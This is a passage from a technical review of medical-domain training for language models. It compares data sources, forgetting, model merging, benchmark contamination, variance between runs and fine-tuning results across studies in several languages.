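On a second task, assigning diagnosis codes to summaries of animal experiments, the continued version scored 76.03, well below GeistBERT (80.74) and the from-scratch version with the same vocabulary (89.22). Adding 13.5 GB of medical text to a strong general encoder made it worse at this task, while training from scratch on that text alone gave one of the best scores. He and colleagues suggest that what the model had learned from general text interfered. The training settings may also be responsible, since the learning rate was high and some runs became unstable. The study did not include a model trained without the translated half of the corpus, so the effect of the translations is unknown.

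### Books, trusted websites and the wider web

*Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* compares sources more directly. It describes MMedLM, a family of multilingual medical decoders, and its corpus of 25.5 billion tokens in English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian and Spanish. The high-quality part of the corpus came from textbooks and medical websites that people had checked. The rest, which was much larger for most of the languages, was web text selected by medical keywords. The developers continued pre-training three general models on successively larger parts of the corpus, then fine-tuned each model on the same medical exam questions. The scores are average accuracy on 8,518 test questions, with each language weighted equally.

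| Text added in continued pre-training | InternLM | InternLM 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.66 | 58.59 | 62.79 |
| English books and websites | 47.38 | 58.28 | 61.39 |
| Books and websites in all six languages | 51.33 | 64.43 | 64.40 |
| The same, plus filtered web text | 55.01 | 67.30 | 67.75 |

The filtered web text added about 3 to 4 points to every model, more than the checked books and websites had added to Llama 3. Sampling error is unlikely to explain gains that large in all three models. But the developers did not match token counts, so the models in the last row also trained on far more text. The experiment shows that lower-grade medical text is worth adding when a developer has the compute to train on all of it, but not whether a web token helps as much as a textbook token, which a developer with a fixed budget needs to know.

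The gains also depended on how well each model already performed. With the full corpus, Llama 3 improved by 13.6 points in Japanese, where it had been weakest, but by only 2.2 in English and 1.0 in Chinese. The value of a source therefore depends partly on whether the general model was already trained on similar text.

Text collected by hand can lack variety, as NACHOS did. *DrBERT* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2023), which introduced NACHOS, compared encoders trained on public French medical text from the web with encoders trained on private hospital records. It also found that an existing biomedical model in another language was a useful starting point for continued pre-training on French, which matters for languages with little medical text.

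A domain corpus is harder to judge when no test covers its field. GeBERTa's variety corpus contains a billion tokens of German laws and court decisions, but none of Dada and colleagues' eight tests is about law, so their experiment does not measure whether legal text helps with legal work.

### What a model forgets

Training a model on text from one field can damage what it knew about others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The training adjusts the same parameters that store the model's general knowledge, and training on medical papers doesn't reward the model for retaining what it knows about economics or how people write on social media. For example, Bressem and colleagues tested GottBERT, a general German encoder, and BioGottBERT, its medical version, on detecting offensive tweets. GottBERT had a macro F1 of 79.19 and BioGottBERT 76.57. Their own encoder, trained only on medical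 text, scored 74.84.

Mannion and colleagues measured the trade-off between medical gains and general losses in their four decoders. They tested the models on medicine and on subjects such as business, computer science, economics and law, in French and English. The table shows the French results from the best checkpoint, with each test weighted by its number of questions. It leaves out philosophy because the published starting score for the largest model appears to be a misprint. The team blended the "merged" models with the originals, as Doll and colleagues did.

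| Model size (parameters) | Medical: before | Medical: after | Medical: merged | Other subjects: before | Other subjects: after | Other subjects: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 31.7 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 45.0 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 27.9 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| 4 billion | 57.5 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| 8 billion | 66.0 | 64.5 | 65.9 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 50.0 |

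Before merging, only the smallest model made a convincing medical gain. It gained 3.0 points, and Wang's rule requires a gap of at least about 2.3 points on 1,776 medical questions. The losses in other subjects were 2.8 to 4.9 points, above the threshold of about 1.5, so they are real. Scores on the English medical tests also fell, by 4.5 points for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest.

Some of this loss may come from a change in how the models answer rather than in what they know. The six medical parts of MMLU are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the fixed answer options. The harder test, which supplies the remaining medical questions and all the other subjects, counts an answer as correct only if the model's most probable output matches the right answer exactly. A model that no longer follows the expected answer format therefore fails such a question even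 if it knows the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's score hardly changed on the MMLU parts (75.9 before, 76.2 after) but fell from 50.2 to 45.9 on the harder medical test. Scores may also fall more on the harder test because its questions are harder, and the published results are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Merging recovered nearly all of the general loss. Mannion and colleagues used spherical linear interpolation, which moves along an arc from one set of parameters to the other instead of along a straight line. If $a$ is the vector of general parameters, $b$ the vector after medical training and $\theta$ the angle between them, the merged parameters are

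$$m = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b$$

Setting $t = 0$ gives the general model, $t = 1$ gives the medical model, and values in between give a blend. When training has moved the parameters only slightly, $\theta$ is small and the result is close to a weighted average. Merging needs no extra text and almost no computing compared with training.

The merged models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters also did better on medical questions than the versions before merging. The 4-billion-parameter model ended 2.4 points above its starting score with no loss in other subjects, the best result in the table. That gain only just passes the threshold, and it is probably somewhat inflated because Mannion and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the same tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, merging only returned both scores to their starting values, so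 training and merging together produced no gain that these tests could measure. Mannion and colleagues cite a 2026 study of finance models in which other merging methods worked well, but that study compared merging methods, not training corpora.

Mixing general text into the training corpus is the other common protection. Each batch then includes ordinary documents, so if a parameter change makes the model worse at predicting them, the loss rises and later updates tend to reverse the change. With a fixed token budget, however, adding general text leaves room for fewer domain tokens. Several of the experiments on code, mathematics and tables used such mixes, with domain text making up 16% to 30% of the total. When Li and colleagues added table pages in such a mix, the model's general score barely changed. These teams kept the general share fixed, so their results do not show how little general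 text would be enough.

The MMedLM experiment measured the effect of mixing languages rather than subjects. Continued pre-training on English medical text alone lowered Llama 3's average score across six languages from 62.79 to 61.39, which the developers attribute to overfitting on English. Adding books and websites in the other five languages raised it to 64.40. InternLM 2 showed the same pattern with a much smaller initial drop, while the weaker InternLM gained at both steps.

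Encoders trained from scratch can also benefit from a mix. Dada and colleagues' variety corpus was still about three-quarters formal German text, and the smaller GeBERTa model trained on it improved on medical terms without getting worse on news and Wikipedia. Bressem and colleagues, whose corpus was entirely medical, recommend including some general text for the same reason. A hospital that will use an encoder only to code discharge notes may not need it to handle other text, such as tweets, and can train it on medical text alone. A decoder that has to follow instructions and explain its answers in ordinary language needs to retain more of what it learned in earlier training.

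## How far the measured gains can be trusted

Many of the gains from curation on medical exams are between one and three points. Test questions that leaked into the training text can produce a gain of that size, and so can chance differences between training runs. A real gain may also disappear once the developer fine-tunes the model, or matter little because a newer general model does better without medical training.

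### Test questions in the training text

The medical benchmarks are public, and many websites reproduce their questions with answers and explanations. A model that trains on these pages may learn the answers to test questions instead of the medicine behind them, a problem researchers call contamination.

The usual check for test questions in the training data is n-gram matching, which looks for shared runs of $n$ consecutive words. A program removes any training example that contains a run of, say, 13 words from a test question. A 60-word question has 48 such runs, and altering one word breaks at most 13 of them, so a copy with up to three altered words always shares at least one.

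Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, used this method to clean fine-tuning data for Qwen3.6-27B, a general model. They compared 30,058 candidate training examples with 16,303 questions from ten public medical test sets. They found only 188 matches by looking for exact copies and another 3,827 by looking for shared 13-word runs, together 13.4% of the examples. Nearly all the matches came from two collections of worked answers to medical questions.

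Some of the 3,827 matches may be false alarms. The phrase "which of the following is the most appropriate next step in the management of this patient" has 16 words, so two unrelated exam questions can share a 13-word run. The method also misses rewritten and translated questions, so rephrasing a corpus with a language model could hide leaked questions from a later check.

The share of leaked questions in a web corpus is probably far below 13.4%, because these examples came from exam-style data. But curation could raise it. A page of practice questions with explanations is instructive and full of medical terms, so the usual filters would keep it. Training on the filtered corpus for five passes would then repeat each leaked question five times. Contamination of the general starting model matters less when comparing corpora, since the models trained on raw and curated text both inherit it. Agha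 and Anwar could not rule it out for Qwen3.6, which came out after the benchmarks.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 finished models for memorised questions by showing each one only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The strongest models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. A match does not prove memorisation, because a model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive options. The models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on those they could, which suggests that memorised questions do not explain most of their scores.

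### Switched answers

After cleaning their data, Agha and Anwar fine-tuned five versions of Qwen3.6-27B and tested them on the 2,450 text questions of MedXpertQA, a hard medical exam with ten options per question. They compared each version's answers question by question with those of the original model, which got 1,072 right.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Share of questions that switched |
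|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.8 | – | – | – |
| A: short worked answers, some repeated up to eight times | 26.9 | 566 | 153 | 29.3% |
| B: mostly long answers written by the original model | 41.7 | 216 | 165 | 15.6% |
| C: as B, in a 50/50 mix with clinical cases | 41.3 | 218 | 159 | 15.4% |
| D: as B, with a stronger adapter setting | 42.2 | 242 | 204 | 18.2% |
| E: short answers written by experts | 41.7 | 211 | 160 | 15.1% |

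Versions B to E scored within 2.4 points of the original, but each switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on at least 15% of the questions. Some of these switches came from answers that reached the length limit. Without those questions, the share falls to 12.8–14.5%.

On a 500-question sample of MedMCQA, version B scored 2.2 points higher than the original. It answered 41 questions correctly that the original got wrong, but got 30 wrong that the original got right, so the improvement could easily be luck. Even if the improvement is real, a clinic that switched to version B would get wrong answers to some questions that the original answers correctly.

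The same thing can happen between a raw and a curated model, but most curation studies publish only totals, which would not show it. Agha and Anwar found no specialty or body system in which the losses were concentrated, but several of their categories had fewer than 130 questions.

Each version was trained only once. A second run with the same data would also change some answers, so without one it is impossible to tell how much of the 15% comes from the choice of training data.

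### One training run per corpus

Sampling error leaves out chance differences between training runs, which come from the order of the documents and, in training from scratch, the starting parameters. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a team trains $r$ models on each of two corpora. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

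In the extraction experiments with billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.0 points. At 1.0 point, the difference between two corpora with one run each has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it has to exceed about 2.8 points to be convincing. Detecting a one-point difference would take eight runs per corpus. Results probably vary less between runs in continued pre-training than in training from scratch, because all runs start from the same model, but few medical studies have measured this.

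Choosing the best of several results makes the problem worse. If six recipes are equally good and scores vary by one point between runs, the best of the six will on average score 1.3 points higher than a typical run. Agha and Anwar acknowledge a related weakness in their study, that they designed later versions after seeing how earlier ones did on the same test.

Repeating the comparison on several models gives similar protection against chance results, and takes less compute if some of the models are small. If curation made no difference, a test on eight models would favour the curated corpus over the raw one on all eight only once in 256 times.

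### Accuracy and relative scores

Some studies report how a model compares with others instead of how many questions it answers correctly. Examples include the win probabilities in the French encoder experiments and preferences from a language-model judge. Such scores can make a modest gain look large. After FineMed-de training and merging, Qwen2.5-7B beat a general 24-billion-parameter model 3.5 times as often as before, while its accuracy gap to that model only fell from 12.9 to 6.7 points.

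The FineMed-de team later tracked both kinds of score during training. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, continued the pre-training of eight Qwen models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the same German corpus. They tested 18 checkpoints of each, after merging, on medical exams and on open questions where GPT-5-mini chose between the adapted model's answer and the original's. To measure how quickly the scores levelled off, they fitted a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

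$$\text{gain}(t) = G\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of training tokens, $G$ is the total gain and $\tau$ sets how quickly the curve rises. The curve reaches 90% of the total gain at $t = \tau \ln 10$, or about $2.3\tau$. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. Only six models had usable curves for both, and the difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.06$).

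The judge's ratings of separate qualities suggest why. Clarity, helpfulness and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training. A model's style can therefore improve before it has learned much medicine, and a team that relies on a judge might stop training too soon or rate a corpus highly because it improved the model's style. Doll and colleagues also used HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. On a German subset of 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, only two of the eight adapted models scored higher than their original versions.

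### Exam questions and clinical tasks

Multiple-choice exams let a model recognise the right answer without being able to produce it. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from their exam questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only about 6 points of the drop, since a model that knows 76% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 82%. Some of the remaining drop comes from questions such as "which of the following is true?", which have no single answer without the options. Accuracy fell most for MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, the only medical models in the comparison.

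Exam gains may not carry over to clinical work either. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 biomedical models with the general models they were built from on six clinical tasks, and 11 did worse. A developer who chose a corpus by its MedQA score could therefore end up with a model that handles hospital documents less well than the one they started from.

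### What remains after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of the task before using it. If fine-tuning brings a model pre-trained on uncurated text to the same level as one pre-trained on curated text, curating the corpus was wasted effort.

Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, tested this in Italian with six models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 14 clinical tasks, once directly and once after continued pre-training on 406 million words of medical text, including 126 million from emergency department records. The table shows average scores across five types of task, such as finding medical terms and answering exam questions.

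| Model | Fine-tuning only | Continued pre-training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 55.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 61.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 63.9 | 57.9 |

Continued pre-training helped one model and made five worse. The one gain, for a version of Gemma, came from only two of the five task types, linking examinations to their results (24.0 to 47.2) and exam questions (51.6 to 61.8), and scores on the other three fell. The base version of Gemma lost 21 points, which suggests that pre-training damaged it. The learning rate may have been too high for these tasks, since the team chose it by comparing training loss. The results are strong evidence against this recipe but weaker evidence against continued pre-training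 in general.

French results are more favourable. In *Trade-offs in Medical LLM Adaptation*, Belmadani, El Khettari et al. (2026) compared continued pre-training, fine-tuning and the combination across three model families and several sizes. On multiple-choice questions the combination most often scored best, but its lead over fine-tuning alone was small and frequently not significant, so they recommend fine-tuning as the default. On open questions, continued pre-training consistently brought the wording of answers closer to the references, whereas fine-tuning often made the generated text worse. Overlap in wording is a weak measure of medical correctness, but language-model judges also rated the combination above fine-tuning alone. *Medical Knowledge Adaptation for Large Language Models* had found much the same in French a year earlier. The combination was best overall, while fine-tuning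 alone gave solid results and needed less compute.

*Thesis Proposal* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2026), a paper from the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, estimates the computing needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model by each of three methods. Continued pre-training on 2.4 billion words takes about 600 times as much computing as fine-tuning on 4 million words, and training on worked reasoning takes about 11 times as much as fine-tuning. The paper proposes comparing the three methods in English, Italian and Spanish on models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters, but has no results yet. One of its hypotheses is that continued pre-training followed by fine-tuning will beat fine-tuning alone on every task, which the Italian experiment contradicts for most small models.

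All of these studies compare continued pre-training with none. Testing whether a better corpus leaves a lasting advantage requires training models on raw and curated text, then fine-tuning them identically. The experiment with rebuilt figures and text from biomedical papers did this, and the model trained on the rebuilt corpus still outperformed the one trained on raw captions after fine-tuning. In MMedLM, the model trained with filtered web text also did better after fine-tuning on exam questions, but it was trained on more tokens.

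The French encoders' results on Doctolib's large clinical dataset suggest that the advantage of curation probably shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. Hospitals rarely have that many labelled examples, so curation may help them more.

### Specialised models and newer general ones

A fair test of specialisation compares a medical model with a general model of the same size and age. In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several medical and general models on five medical benchmarks that combine images and text. They built their own medical models by continuing to pre-train Qwen3.5 on about 55 billion tokens of books, papers, web pages and general data, then fine-tuning the results. They also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

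| Model | Kind | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 77.2 |
| GPT-5 | General | 73.9 |
| InfiMed2-27B | Medical | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General | 67.4 |
| InfiMed2-4B | Medical | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 60.2 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | Medical | 57.0 |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 55.2 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical | 44.6 |

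Specialisation added about 6 points at both sizes, which put InfiMed2-4B ahead of a general model with more than twice as many parameters. The comparison does not separate the effect of the corpus from that of the later training. The strongest general model in the table still leads by 3.5 points, and the table leaves out newer ones such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

The two older medical models with 32 billion parameters scored below a general model with 4 billion. General models can therefore overtake a specialised model soon after its release. The corpus stays useful for longer, because a developer can train a newer general model on it, as Zhu and colleagues did with the rebuilt papers. But newer models also start with more medical knowledge, so the same corpus may improve them less.

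Results on text exams are more even. Across the 3,076 questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, MedGemma 27B scored 84.7%, ahead of two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. MedGemma 4B scored 78.1% and beat three of the five small general models from other companies, all of them larger. Two general models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest scores on MedQA, both 94.7%.

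Older medical models have fallen further behind. BioMistral-7B is Mistral 7B with further pre-training on English biomedical papers. In their FineMed-de study, Doll and colleagues found that it averaged 43.6% on German medical tests, or 48.2% after merging, against 49.7% for a general Mistral model of the same size. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) includes a harder test, in which two physicians scored answers to written patient cases out of 18 points. On 64 general-practice cases in English, BioMistral-7B had a median of 9 and OpenAI's o3 had 18. This second comparison is weak evidence about specialisation itself, since o3 is a far more capable model.

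### Reasons to specialise that remain

Hospitals often cannot send patient records to an outside company, so a model that runs on their own computers may be the only one they can use. It also costs less per question and needs no outside connection for patient data, which matters most to small and rural hospitals. General models with 4 to 9 billion parameters run on the same hardware and have the same advantages, so a specialised model is worthwhile in this setting only if it beats a general model of similar size or comes close to a larger one that the hospital cannot run.

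Doll and colleagues tested the second possibility in their experiment with eight Qwen models. Medical training raised Qwen2.5-7B's preference score against the general 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means parity. The 3-billion-parameter model gained much less against the 7-billion one, from 0.07 to 0.16. These scores are based on judge preferences, so part of the improvement is probably style.

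On a narrow task, fine-tuning can help a small model outperform a much larger one. In the Italian study, the fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B averaged 63.9 on the tasks it had trained on, while the general Qwen3-32B, given only four examples of each task in its prompt, averaged 54.7. On six datasets that neither model had trained on, the small model averaged 39.3 and the large one 61.7. A hospital could use the small model to fill in one kind of form, but a general assistant needs the large model's broader knowledge.

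The case for specialising is strongest in languages where general models are weak. In *HealMed* (2026), three large general models answered healthcare exam questions from a set called HeadQA in nine languages:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0 | 66.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 65.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.0 | 37.3 | 9.3 |

The scores differ by multiples of 1.33 points, so there were probably 75 questions per language, which would give most scores a standard error of 4 to 6 points. Most of the drops are far larger than that. Newer general models may do better, but the gap is wide enough that training on local medical text could still help.

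Training text has to be in the language the model will be used in. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports MedQA scores for a small general model further trained on medical questions. The model answered 28.4% of the Swedish questions correctly before this training, 10.9% after training on English data alone, 68.7% after training on Swedish data, and 71.8% after training on both. The 10.9% score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers in Swedish. This was fine-tuning on questions, which a team can translate. Continued pre-training needs far more text, and languages such as Zulu have little medical text to collect, let alone filter.
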